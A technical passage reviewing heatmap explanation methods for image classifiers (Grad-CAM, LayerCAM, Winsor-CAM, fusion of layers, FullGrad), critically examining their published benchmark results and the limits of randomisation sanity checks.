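They ran each method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer, then enlarged the maps to the grid's 448×448 pixels. In VGG-19, the middle and final layers were the ninth and sixteenth convolutional layers. Applying Grad-CAM at an earlier layer means treating more of the network as g, while applying a pixel method at a later layer means treating the feature maps as its input. Input×gradient normally multiplies each pixel value by its gradient. At a hidden layer, it multiplies each activation by its gradient, and adding the results across channels gives the HiResCAM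 formula.

At the input, the positive values of input×gradient and integrated gradients were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. These input-layer maps are usually compared with Grad-CAM at the final layer, which makes Grad-CAM look far superior. When all three methods were applied at the final layer, however, they located the right photograph about equally well. At the input of VGG-19, Grad-CAM highlighted edges in all four photographs regardless of class, and its median score was below 0.25, the score of an evenly spread map.

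Rao and colleagues first reported this pattern on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. They later repeated the comparison at many depths of seven networks, adding VGG-19, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. In all seven, input×gradient and integrated gradients improved steadily towards the final layer, while Grad-CAM scored poorly until close to that layer. Ablation-CAM, which also gives each feature map a single weight, behaved like Grad-CAM. Only layer-wise relevance propagation scored well throughout, at least with the settings Rao and colleagues mainly used.

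Five of the seven networks end in global average pooling and a linear classifier, so the match at the final layer follows from algebra. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree in such networks, so Grad-CAM also matches input×gradient. Integrated gradients gives the same result if its reference is all zeros, because the gradients of a linear function don't change along the path. The two VGG networks are more informative because their classifiers are nonlinear, so the methods could have disagreed. On VGG-19, the methods' localisation scores were also strongly correlated at the final layer, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids.

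By contrast, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's scores at the final layer and integrated gradients' scores at the input was only 0.30 on VGG-19 and 0.16 on ResNet-152. When a Grad-CAM map and a pixel map disagree, the difference in layers may therefore matter more than the difference in formulas.

On this test, essentially all of Grad-CAM's apparent lead over input×gradient and integrated gradients comes from working at the final layer, where the task is easier. By that layer, the network has already separated the objects and discarded much of the irrelevant detail, and any of the three methods can take advantage of that. Grad-CAM is still useful for finding objects, because a user who wants a location has good reason to choose the layer where locating is easy. But the result undermines the argument that Grad-CAM must explain the network better because its maps look cleaner than pixel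 maps.

The test can penalize a map for marking real evidence in another photograph, such as a similar breed of dog. Some of the poor results at the input also come from noisy gradients. Blurring the integrated-gradients map raised its score above Grad-CAM's on VGG-19, so the pixel map did contain information about location. Explaining more of the network is harder, but a scattered map doesn't prove that the explanation has failed.

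### Randomising the weights

Grad-CAM's defenders can also point to a well-known test that it passed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if random numbers replace the network's learned weights. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't help anyone debug the model.

They ran the test in several ways. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, block by block from the class scores back to the input, in 17 steps. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact. They also trained networks on small collections of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images, so a heatmap that reflects the link between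 images and labels should look different for these networks than for normally trained ones.

Grad-CAM's maps changed when the weights changed, and they became more disconnected when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same pictures no matter how much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such pictures with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

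Grad-CAM's pass was less clear on one of the measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of two pictures. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps remained similar by this measure even after randomisation, scoring near the top with the two methods that failed. One likely reason is that enlarged Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so they have little fine detail that could differ.

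#### Criticism of the test

Binder and colleagues object to ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. They prove that uncorrelated maps get close to the best possible SSIM score, so a method that returned pure noise would do extremely well. Gradients are noisy too, which gives gradient methods an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network. When they instead covered the highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and measured how much the prediction fell, guided backpropagation beat plain gradients, input×gradient and integrated gradients. Covering patches is also an imperfect test, but the reversal shows that a poor result under randomisation doesn't settle which method is more faithful.

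They also argue that a good explanation should sometimes survive randomisation. If φ doesn't respond to some part of the image, no choice of g can make the score depend on it. When they kept the early layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest, plain areas such as a lake and grass remained unimportant in the explanations. This is correct, because the early layers had hardly responded to those areas.

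Strong activations tend to persist for a related reason. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another equally large group, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights. Grad-CAM adds up weighted activations, so cells with strong activations in many feature maps are likely to stand out whatever the weights are.

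Other researchers have found that the results depend on how one runs the test. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients failed when the test ignored the signs of the method's values and passed when it kept them. They also cite studies in which the same method did well or badly depending on the model and the task. They advise using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges these criticisms and similarly uses the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool".

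#### Why passing does not cover the earlier layers

Even clearly passing the randomisation test would show only that the heatmap depends on the weights. For Grad-CAM, cascading randomisation begins in g, the part that supplies the channel weights, so the map can change before the test randomises any convolutional layer. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, the test randomises only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, which come after all the convolutions. A Grad-CAM map could therefore pass that version without any change to φ.

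Randomising an early layer does change φ and therefore the feature maps, so Grad-CAM's map will usually change too. This doesn't show that the map explains what the early layer does. Suppose the filter in the five-pixel example is replaced with one that copies the pixel one place to the right instead of two. Cell 3 then copies pixel 4, which is 0, so the score falls to 0. The value 6 now appears in cell 4, and the Grad-CAM patch moves there because the averaged weight applies to every cell. The map passes the test because it changed when φ did, even though the original map marked pixel 3 when the evidence was at pixel 5.

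Taimeskhanov and colleagues note a similar gap in practice, where Grad-CAM passes these tests but highlights areas that a network can't use. Checking whether a patch is in the right place requires changing the pixels while keeping the weights fixed. With the original five-pixel filter, changing pixel 5 changes the score, but changing pixel 3 has no effect.

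## Using an earlier layer or combining several

When the last convolutional layer's grid is too coarse, as it can be for a small nodule on an X-ray, a user can take the map from an earlier layer, which has a finer grid, or combine maps from several layers into one. Both options bring in features that are less specific to the class, so it is worth first checking, with one multiplication, whether the last layer's grid is too coarse.

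### Counting the cells under an object

The cells of a grid with H rows and W columns are all the same size, so each covers 1/(H·W) of the image. An object that covers a fraction ρ of the image therefore covers about

n = ρ · H · W

cells. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use this count to choose layers. For a lesion that covers 3% of the image, n is 0.03 × 49, or about 1.5, on a 7×7 grid. In an image 224 pixels wide, a square lesion of this size measures about 39 pixels on each side, only slightly more than the 32 pixels of one cell.

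| Grid | Cells | Cells under a 3% lesion | Width of the lesion in cells, if square | Smallest object that covers four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 49 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 8.2% of the image |
| 14×14 | 196 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.0% |
| 28×28 | 784 | 23.5 | 4.8 | 0.5% |

The last column uses a threshold that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues derive from how the pointing game works. Bilinear enlargement creates no new maximum, so the brightest point of the finished map lies at the centre of a cell. The map scores a hit only if the object contains that centre. An object narrower than a cell can fall between two centres, and then no map from this layer can score a hit, whatever its weights. To protect against this, they require the object to span at least two cells in each direction, or four cells in total.

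The argument is loose. An object one cell wide and one cell tall already contains a cell centre. An object two cells wide and two cells tall always contains a whole cell, which is a safer margin, but the brightest cell could still be a neighbour that the object only partly covers. The count also doesn't account for shape, so a long crack can have the area of ten cells and be narrower than one. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues call this a geometric argument, not a theorem, so four cells is best treated as a rule of thumb.

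Neighbouring layers often have the same grid size, so going back a few layers may not give a finer grid. The last three blocks of ResNet-50 all output 7×7 grids, so combining them gives three maps with 49 cells each, and the lesion still covers 1.5 cells in every map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore use at most one layer per grid size, always the deepest of that size, because its features are the most closely tied to the classes.

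A finer grid also makes each cell's position more reliable. In VGG-16, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide at the deepest layer with a 14×14 grid but only 92 pixels wide at the deepest with a 28×28 grid, so the evidence behind a bright cell in the 28×28 map must lie within a much smaller area around it. That map also explains slightly more of the network, since its gradients pass through three more convolutional layers.

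### Why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers

Ordinary Grad-CAM seldom works on the earlier, finer layer, mainly because it gives each feature map a single weight. An early edge filter responds to both the cat and the dog, and the gradients at the two animals can cancel out when Grad-CAM averages them to compute that weight.

In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that gradients in early layers can flip sign because later weights excite some features and inhibit others. Measurements by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also suggest that averaging loses more of the gradient in early layers. At layers with a 28×28 or 30×30 grid, the strongest spatial pattern typically held only about 14% of the squared gradient, less than half its share at the last layer. Averaging can't keep more than the strongest pattern's share, so Grad-CAM discards at least about 86% of the squared gradient at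 these layers in a typical image.

LayerCAM, a method from 2021, changes the weights so that earlier layers become usable. Cai writes it as HiResCAM with one extra step, a ReLU on each gradient:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j) )

LayerCAM weights each cell by its own gradient if that gradient is positive, and by zero otherwise. For example, if an edge filter has the value 1 along the outlines of a cat and a dog, with gradients of 0.2 on the cat and −0.2 on the dog, the cat's cells get 0.2 and the dog's cells get 0.

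Dropping the negative gradients would not be enough by itself. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) describes implementations of Grad-CAM that average only the positive gradients, because negative ones are thought to mark places where another class is present. In the example, this average is positive, but it multiplies the whole feature map, so the dog's outline becomes as bright as the cat's.

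HiResCAM would also separate the two animals here. LayerCAM's extra ReLU makes a difference when many feature maps are active at the same cell. Let two filters both have the value 1 at two neighbouring cells:

| Cell | Gradients of the two filters | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 and −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.4 and −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

HiResCAM's values change sign from one cell to the next, and over hundreds of feature maps this can produce a speckled picture. LayerCAM's map is smoother and easier to read because it leaves out the negative contributions. As a result, it marks the second cell as strong support for the class, even though that cell counts against the class on balance.

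Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a sign of this problem when they randomised the classifier's weights and recomputed the maps of 60 brain scans. The rank correlation between the new and original maps was 0.92 for LayerCAM, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM. This is probably because random weights leave about half of the gradients positive at every cell, so the sum of the positive terms mostly follows how active the cell is. LayerCAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 30.7% of scans, the highest rate of any existing method they tried, but its maps are weak evidence about what the classifier used because they barely depend on the classifier.

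This test and the comparison by Wall and colleagues both took LayerCAM's maps from the last layer, where LayerCAM is little needed, so neither shows how well it works in the shallow layers it was designed for. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) describes LayerCAM's purpose as extracting semantic features from shallow layers, but treats noise in those layers as an unsolved problem.

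### Winsor-CAM

Winsor-CAM, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2026, keeps Grad-CAM's averaged weights and tries to compensate for their weakness by combining every convolutional layer. It is named after Winsorization, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with a less extreme limit.

The program computes an ordinary Grad-CAM map Lᵢ at each layer i and enlarges them all to the size of the network's largest grid. It also gives each layer an importance score, the average of its channel weights with negative results set to zero:

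Γᵢ = ReLU( averageₖ αᵢₖ )

A variant scores each layer by its largest channel weight instead of the average. The user chooses a percentile of the positive scores, and the program lowers any score above it to that value so that one or two layers don't dominate. The program then converts the scores to weights between 0.1 and 1, leaving zeros at zero, and adds up the weighted maps.

Suppose five layers have scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 11. Their weights depend on p as follows:

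| Score | Weight at p = 100 | Weight at p = 50 | Weight at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The layer with the highest score carries 64% of the total weight at p = 100 and 31% at p = 50. At p = 0, all the layers with a positive score count equally. High scores usually belong to deep layers, so raising p shifts the emphasis from edges and textures to larger shapes.

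Wall and colleagues interpret a score of zero to mean that a layer has no positive influence on the class, but a layer can also score zero when positive and negative weights cancel. If a layer has two feature maps with weights of 1 and −1, the average is zero and the program drops the layer, although one of the maps supported the class.

The importance scores also depend on the arbitrary scale of a layer's weights. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten doesn't change any prediction. The layer's Grad-CAM map also stays the same, because its feature maps become ten times larger and its gradients ten times smaller. But its importance score falls to a tenth of its previous value, so two networks that compute the same function can have different Winsor-CAM maps.

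#### How much the clipping adds

For their main test, Wall and colleagues adapted six ImageNet networks to the PASCAL VOC 2012 classes and computed maps for 928 photographs. They measured overlap, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object's outline, divided by the total area the two cover. With DenseNet121, overlap was 46.8% for Winsor-CAM and 39.0% for Grad-CAM at the last layer.

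Wall and colleagues obtained the 46.8% by trying eleven values of p on each photograph and keeping the one with the best result, separately for each measure. They say this simulates an expert adjusting p by hand. But an expert explaining a new image has no correct outline to compare with, and taking the best of eleven results raises the average even if p has no meaning. They also report results with the same p for every photograph, which are a fairer guide. All the figures below are for photographs that the network classified correctly.

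| Map, DenseNet121 | Overlap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 39.0% | 0.623 | 0.242 |
| Plain average of all layers | 42.8% | 0.648 | 0.207 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 0 throughout | 44.2% | 0.643 | 0.208 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 70 throughout | 44.5% | 0.638 | 0.213 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 100 throughout | 44.3% | 0.637 | 0.215 |
| Winsor-CAM, best p for each photograph | 46.8% | 0.656 | 0.197 |

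Winsor-CAM leads in overlap by 7.8 points. Plain averaging provides 3.8 of these, the method's own weighting adds 1.7 at the best fixed p, and picking p for each photograph adds the other 2.3. The choice of fixed p hardly affected overlap, which stayed between 44.1% and 44.5% across all eleven values. On insertion and deletion, no fixed p did better than the plain average.

Wall and colleagues chose DenseNet121 as their representative network because it gave the best results, but it is the only one of the six in which plain averaging improved overlap.

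| Network | Last layer | Plain average of all layers | Winsor-CAM, best p for each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| InceptionV3 | 37.4% | 37.0% | 40.4% |
| VGG-16 | 36.7% | 34.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 33.4% | 38.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 31.4% | 30.8% | 35.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.8% | 28.0% | 39.1% |

A DenseNet's structure may explain the exception. Each layer in a block passes its output directly to all the later layers of the block, so the last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,024 feature maps that reach the classifier. If the last-layer map used only the output of that convolution, as the description suggests, it left out most of the feature maps at that resolution. Averaging just the layers of the final block, which all have 7×7 grids, already gives an overlap of 42.5%. Nearly all the benefit of averaging therefore came from layers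 with the same resolution as the last one, and a Grad-CAM map of the complete block output might have given a similar overlap.

For the other five networks, Wall and colleagues report Winsor-CAM only with the best p for each photograph. With that choice, it scores between 0.7 points below and 3.6 points above the last layer. On DenseNet121, choosing p with the answer known added 2.3 points, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain with a fixed p. However, plain averaging improved deletion in five of the six networks, which suggests that the earlier layers contain some useful information.

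### Fusing two resolutions

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined far fewer layers. Their method, SVD-Fusion CAM, keeps only the strongest gradient patterns and computes one map at the last layer and another at an earlier layer with a finer grid. Its weights vary from cell to cell. The method then rescales both maps from 0 to 1, enlarges them and takes a weighted average.

The researchers tested the method on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs. They chose the layers and weights using separate images, so these choices weren't fitted to the test images. For the scans, they combined a 30×30 grid with the final 8×8 grid in equal parts. For the photographs, where objects are larger, they combined 28×28 with 7×7 and gave the finer grid a third of the weight.

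They applied the same fusion to SVD-Grad-CAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM that gives each feature map a single weight. The table shows how often the brightest point of the map fell on the target.

| Images and weights | Last layer only | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, one weight per feature map | 20.5% | 18.7% |
| Brain scans, weights that vary by position | 25.8% | 43.3% |
| Photographs, one weight per feature map | 90.0% | 90.5% |
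| Photographs, weights that vary by position | 91.2% | 94.7% |

Fusion helped a great deal on the brain scans, but only when the weights varied by position. With one weight per feature map, it made the other two localisation measures worse on both collections. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that averaging two diffuse maps produces a blurrier one, whereas well-placed peaks reinforce each other. In the Winsor-CAM results, averaging plain Grad-CAM maps also reduced overlap in most networks.

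#### Small objects gain most

Fusion helped small objects most, as expected if the coarse grid is the problem. It raised pointing accuracy by 21.4 percentage points for photographed objects that covered less than 5% of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those that covered more than 35%. Both figures compare the fused map with the same method at the last layer, so a weak competing method can't have inflated them.

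Fusion improved pointing accuracy at every object size. For small objects, it also raised the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside the object and the overlap with the annotated box, but it lowered both over the whole collection. The effect on these two measures reversed between groups whose objects covered an average of 6.7% and 9.3% of the image, or 3.3 and 4.5 cells of the 7×7 grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues think the finer grid sharpens the peak but spreads the rest of the map over a finer structure, which does more harm when the object is large.

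This is close to the predicted four cells, but it doesn't establish a sharp threshold, because the change of sign is in a group average and each group also includes all the smaller objects. Across the full set of brain scans, the share of the heatmap inside the tumour fell slightly with fusion, even though the average tumour covered only about two cells.

The three tumour types show that the count limits what a map can resolve without predicting how well it will do.

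| Tumour type | Cells at 8×8 | Brightest point inside, last layer | Brightest point inside, fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pituitary tumour | 0.90 | 7.3% | 27.7% |
| Glioma | 2.47 | 14.6% | 23.6% |
| Meningioma | 2.98 | 53.4% | 75.1% |

Pituitary tumours cover less than one cell of the last-layer grid, and ordinary Grad-CAM hit only 1.3% of them. But fusion raised the hit rate by just as many points for meningiomas, which cover three times as many cells. Gliomas cover nearly as many cells as meningiomas and were far harder to hit. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that gliomas have indistinct edges and that the classifier may use the swelling around them, which lies outside the tumour's outline. If it does, a faithful map would score poorly however fine the grid.

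Counting the cells that cover a tumour also doesn't show which finer layer is best. A 15×15 grid would already give the average tumour about seven cells, but a 30×30 grid was selected for the brain scans.

### What fusion costs

Early layers add noise, and the more of them a fused map includes, the worse the problem can get. Wall and colleagues also trained DenseNet121 on PolypGen, a collection of images of the bowel in which some show polyps (small growths). Plain averages of Grad-CAM maps from different parts of the network gave these results:

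| Layers averaged | Overlap with the polyp | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolution only | 31.3% | 0.461 |
| Final dense block | 34.1% | 0.423 |
| Final two dense blocks | 29.3% | 0.485 |
| Final three dense blocks | 27.3% | 0.523 |
| All layers | 26.5% | 0.530 |

Both measures got steadily worse once the average included layers before the final block. Winsor-CAM recovered most of this loss by giving early layers less weight. But with the same p for every image, its overlap was at most 34.8%, about the same as the plain average of the final block.

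Combining layers also requires more choices. Winsor-CAM users must choose a value of p, whether to use the average or the largest channel weight, and which layers to include. For EfficientNet-B0, Wall and colleagues left out most of the convolutional layers because those layers' scores would have distorted the percentiles. SVD-Fusion CAM users must choose a set of grids, a weight for each grid, and how many gradient patterns to keep. The choice of layers alone can change the map, as Talies and colleagues found with their crack-detecting U-Net. Someone who can adjust several settings until the map looks right will tend to get one that matches their expectations, regardless of what the network did.

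A fused map may also separate classes less well, because early features such as edges belong to every object in the picture. The published tests would hardly reveal this. Wall and colleagues used only photographs with a single class, so a map that marked every object would not have scored worse. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights and found that their fused map changed about as much as their one-layer map. That is reassuring, but it doesn't test whether the map changes when the target class switches from cat to dog in the same photograph.

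There is little evidence that fusion makes a map more faithful. On the brain scans, the fused map had a worse deletion score than the same method applied to the last layer alone (0.51 against 0.45) and almost the same insertion score. On the photographs, it was slightly better on both. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the worse deletion score to the test itself, because removing scattered pixels damages a scan less coherently than removing one solid patch. That is plausible, but the main demonstrated benefit of fusion is still that it places the map's peak more accurately.

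Adding maps from different layers also has no clear meaning in terms of the class score. Where nothing bypasses a layer, the contributions at that layer can account for the entire score, so maps from two such layers describe the same evidence at two stages of processing. If the values in each map add up to a score of 6, the combined map adds up to 12, twice the actual score. Rescaling the maps before adding them loses the original totals as well. A combined map also doesn't show which edges in the finer grid led to which ears in the coarser one, so it still doesn't explain the whole network.

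### Other methods called "fusion"

Several methods combine layers in other ways. According to Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, Zoom-CAM (2021) integrates maps over the intermediate layers to recover small objects, Poly-CAM (2024) combines earlier and later layers into a high-resolution map, and FullGrad and Winsor-CAM use all the layers. They note that none of the four provides a criterion for choosing which layers to include.

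Other methods with similar names combine maps from different methods instead of different layers. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) merges a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map. It first removes the weakest values from the Grad-CAM map, then weights each map by how much the class score rises when the input changes from a black image to one showing only the regions that map highlights. Finally, it combines the two values at each pixel, giving a result closer to the larger value when they are similar and closer to their average when they differ. Values of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.795, while values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58.

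Merging the maps may fill in parts of an object that Grad-CAM misses, but it can't make the grid finer. If both maps come from the last layer of ResNet-50, a lesion that fills 3% of the image covers 1.5 cells both before and after merging. The same is true of Union-CAM, an earlier method that Dekdegue and colleagues build on, which also merges a gradient-based map with a Score-CAM-style one.

Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, use only the last convolutional layer and adapt the weights to each image. They warn that LayerCAM's combination of layers may amplify activations unrelated to the target, and that averaging several methods, as Ensemble-CAM does, reduces contrast and blurs boundaries. A "fusion" method may not use a finer grid, so anyone who wants finer detail should check whether it does.

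### A procedure for choosing layers

1. Estimate what share of the image the smallest relevant object covers, and multiply it by the number of cells in the last grid. For a long, thin object, compare its width with the width of a cell as well.
2. If the result is four or more, use the last layer alone. In a ResNet or DenseNet, take the output of the complete final block, not of one convolution inside it.
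3. If the result is below four, go to the deepest layer of the next finer grid and count again. For the 3% lesion, this means moving from 7×7 to 14×14, where it covers 5.9 cells.
4. At that layer, compute HiResCAM and LayerCAM instead of Grad-CAM. Where LayerCAM is bright and HiResCAM is negative, the local gradients count against the class on balance.
5. If the finer map is too speckled to read, combine it with the last-layer map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured the benefit of fusion with their own weights, so theirs is the best-supported version. Fix the layer weights, and p if the method has one, on separate images before looking at the ones that need explaining.
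6. Compute the fused map for a second class in the same image. If the last-layer map moves to another object and the fused map does not, the finer layer is adding outlines that have little to do with the class, and it is better to leave it out.

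## Explaining one prediction through every layer

Fused maps count the same evidence once for every layer, so they don't add up to the class score. FullGrad also covers every layer, but it avoids double counting by crediting only the pixel values and each layer's biases, which enter the calculation from outside.

### Dividing the score between pixels and biases

Srinivas and Fleuret begin with a ReLU network that has no biases. If every pixel value doubles, every sum in the first layer doubles. ReLU passes positive sums through unchanged and sets the others to zero, so its outputs also double. The same happens in each later layer, so the class score doubles. This holds for any positive factor.

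Now raise every pixel by a small fraction ε of its value. The score f(x) must rise by ε · f(x). According to the gradients, it rises by ε times the sum of every pixel's value multiplied by its gradient. The two must agree, so

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Biases break this rule because they stay the same when the pixels double. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. If the extra inputs scale along with the pixels, the score scales as well, and the same argument gives

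f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

A network with one input pixel x and one hidden unit might compute the score f = 0.5·ReLU(2x − 1) + 1. At x = 3, the sum inside the ReLU is 5, so the score is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5.

| Source | Value | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Hidden bias | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3.5 |

A map of pixel gradients would contain only the number 1. If the output bias were 10 instead of 1, the score would be 12.5 and the gradient would still be 1.

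The biases can matter a great deal. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a network that classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly from its bias term alone, compared with 1% for random guessing among the 100 classes. Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature map using averages recorded during training. The shifts act as hidden biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that they are often much larger than the explicit ones. The decomposition also works for networks with activation functions other than ReLU if whatever the gradient leaves unexplained is counted as another bias.

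The identity is well established. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) proves it again for each class separately and reports a numerical error of about 6×10⁻¹⁶, the size of rounding errors. It is less clear what the terms explain. A unit's term is its bias multiplied by its gradient, so a unit with a bias of zero has a term of zero, even if all the evidence for the cat passed through it. The decomposition therefore accounts for the whole score without measuring how much each unit mattered.

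The list is also too long for anyone to read. The network adds each feature map's bias at every cell of that map, so a single photograph produces about 13.5 million bias terms in VGG-16's convolutional layers. A heatmap has to leave most of them out.

### Why one map cannot hold all of it

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that some loss is unavoidable in maps with one number per pixel. Their theorem concerns two properties that such a map might have.

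A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within a region of inputs where no unit switches on or off, the score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A map has *weak dependence* on the input if it depends only on those weights and that constant, and so stays the same throughout the region. A map is *complete*, in the broad sense used here, if some fixed rule can recover the score from the map and the image together. The theorem states that no method can have both properties for piecewise-linear functions in general.

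The proof compares how many numbers the formula and the map contain. With D pixels, the formula for a region has D weights and one constant, which is D + 1 numbers, but the map contains only D. Two different formulas must therefore produce the same map, and no rule can recover both scores from it.

For example, the one-pixel network has the formula f = x + 0.5 wherever x is above 0.5, and another network might have the formula f = x + 2. If the map is the gradient, it is 1 for both networks, so at x = 3 we can't tell from the map and the image whether the score is 3.5 or 5. If the map is the score itself, it is complete, but it changes from 3.5 to 4.5 when x goes from 3 to 4, even though the formula stays the same.

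The counting argument works only if the map varies continuously with the formula, an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret do not state. Without it, a method could encode two numbers as one by interleaving their digits. Such an encoding is no use to someone looking at a heatmap, so the theorem holds for any map that a person might want to read.

Comparing the image with a baseline doesn't help. Integrated gradients is complete in that sense, and Srinivas and Fleuret show what it gives up. Their example has two inputs and the formula x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

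| Input | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The same formula applies at all three points, and the score is always three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Integrated gradients nevertheless ranks x₂ higher at the first point. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counterintuitive, but the ranking fairly describes how the score built up from the baseline, because x₂ counted for more at the start of the path. It misleads only someone who mistakes the attributions for sensitivities.

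The theorem does not apply to networks without biases. Their formulas have no constant, so the gradient has weak dependence and the score can be computed from the gradient and the image. Srinivas and Fleuret treat such networks as a corner case, but *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) describes a ResNet-50 that kept more than 99% of its performance after extra training gradually removed its biases. As with CAM on VGG-16, the explanation applies to the modified network rather than the original.

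### Turning the exact terms into a picture

To make a heatmap, Srinivas and Fleuret compute one map from the pixel terms and one from the bias terms of each feature map in every convolutional layer. They take absolute values, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the photograph and add the maps together. They call the resulting heatmap FullGrad and the exact list of terms full-gradients.

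Each step discards information. In the one-pixel network, taking absolute values turns 3, −0.5 and 1 into 3, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 4.5 instead of 3.5, and the hidden bias's negative contribution now looks positive. Rescaling then removes differences in size between the maps. Suppose two bias maps have the values (4, 0) and (0, −0.01). In the finished picture, both cells have the value 1, although one contributed 400 times as much as the other and in the opposite direction. The picture also omits the biases of fully connected layers, because they have no position.

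VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional feature maps, and FullGrad rescales each to the same maximum. Nearly three quarters of them are in the last six convolutional layers, whose grids are 28×28 or 14×14. These deep, coarse layers therefore probably dominate a FullGrad picture of VGG-16, even though it includes every layer.

Absolute values also weaken class discrimination, because the dog's outline can look as important as the cat's. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* demonstrates this by adding an absolute value to Grad-CAM before it sums over the feature maps. The maps from early layers then showed crisp silhouettes of the objects, but maps for different classes had a correlation close to 1 at every layer except the last. Someone might mistake these silhouettes for high-resolution explanations, though they hardly explain the class.

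In their own tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Srinivas and Fleuret saw the drawback of dropping the signs. In one test, they deleted the pixels that favoured "8" over "3" and measured how far the network's preference moved towards "3". In the other, they deleted the half of the pixels that the map ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. The maps here were not rescaled.

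| Map | Turning an 8 into a 3 (higher is better) | Deleting unimportant pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| Pixel gradients | 11.92 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.00 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 | 0.19 |

The version with signs was better at telling two classes apart, while the version without them was better at finding unimportant pixels. The standard deviations in the digit-changing test were about 20 for all the methods except random deletion, so the exact ranking means little. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend choosing the processing steps to suit the evaluation measure that matters for the application, which means that the picture depends partly on the test its user has in mind.

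### How FullGrad compared with Grad-CAM

The main test used ImageNet photographs and a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. Srinivas and Fleuret first blacked out the most important pixels, as is usual, but several methods did about as well as random deletion because scattered black pixels create edges that distort the network's output. They then blacked out the least important pixels instead, which should change the output little if the map is good. FullGrad caused the least change, ahead of Grad-CAM, pixel gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

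The retraining test deleted the pixels that a map ranked most important from every image in CIFAR-100. A nine-layer VGG network was then retrained on what remained, and its accuracy was measured. If a map finds the pixels that carry the information, accuracy should fall sharply. Averaged over three runs, it fell furthest with FullGrad. Retraining makes black pixels familiar input, but it also allows the new network to use cues that the old one did not, including the shape of the deleted regions.

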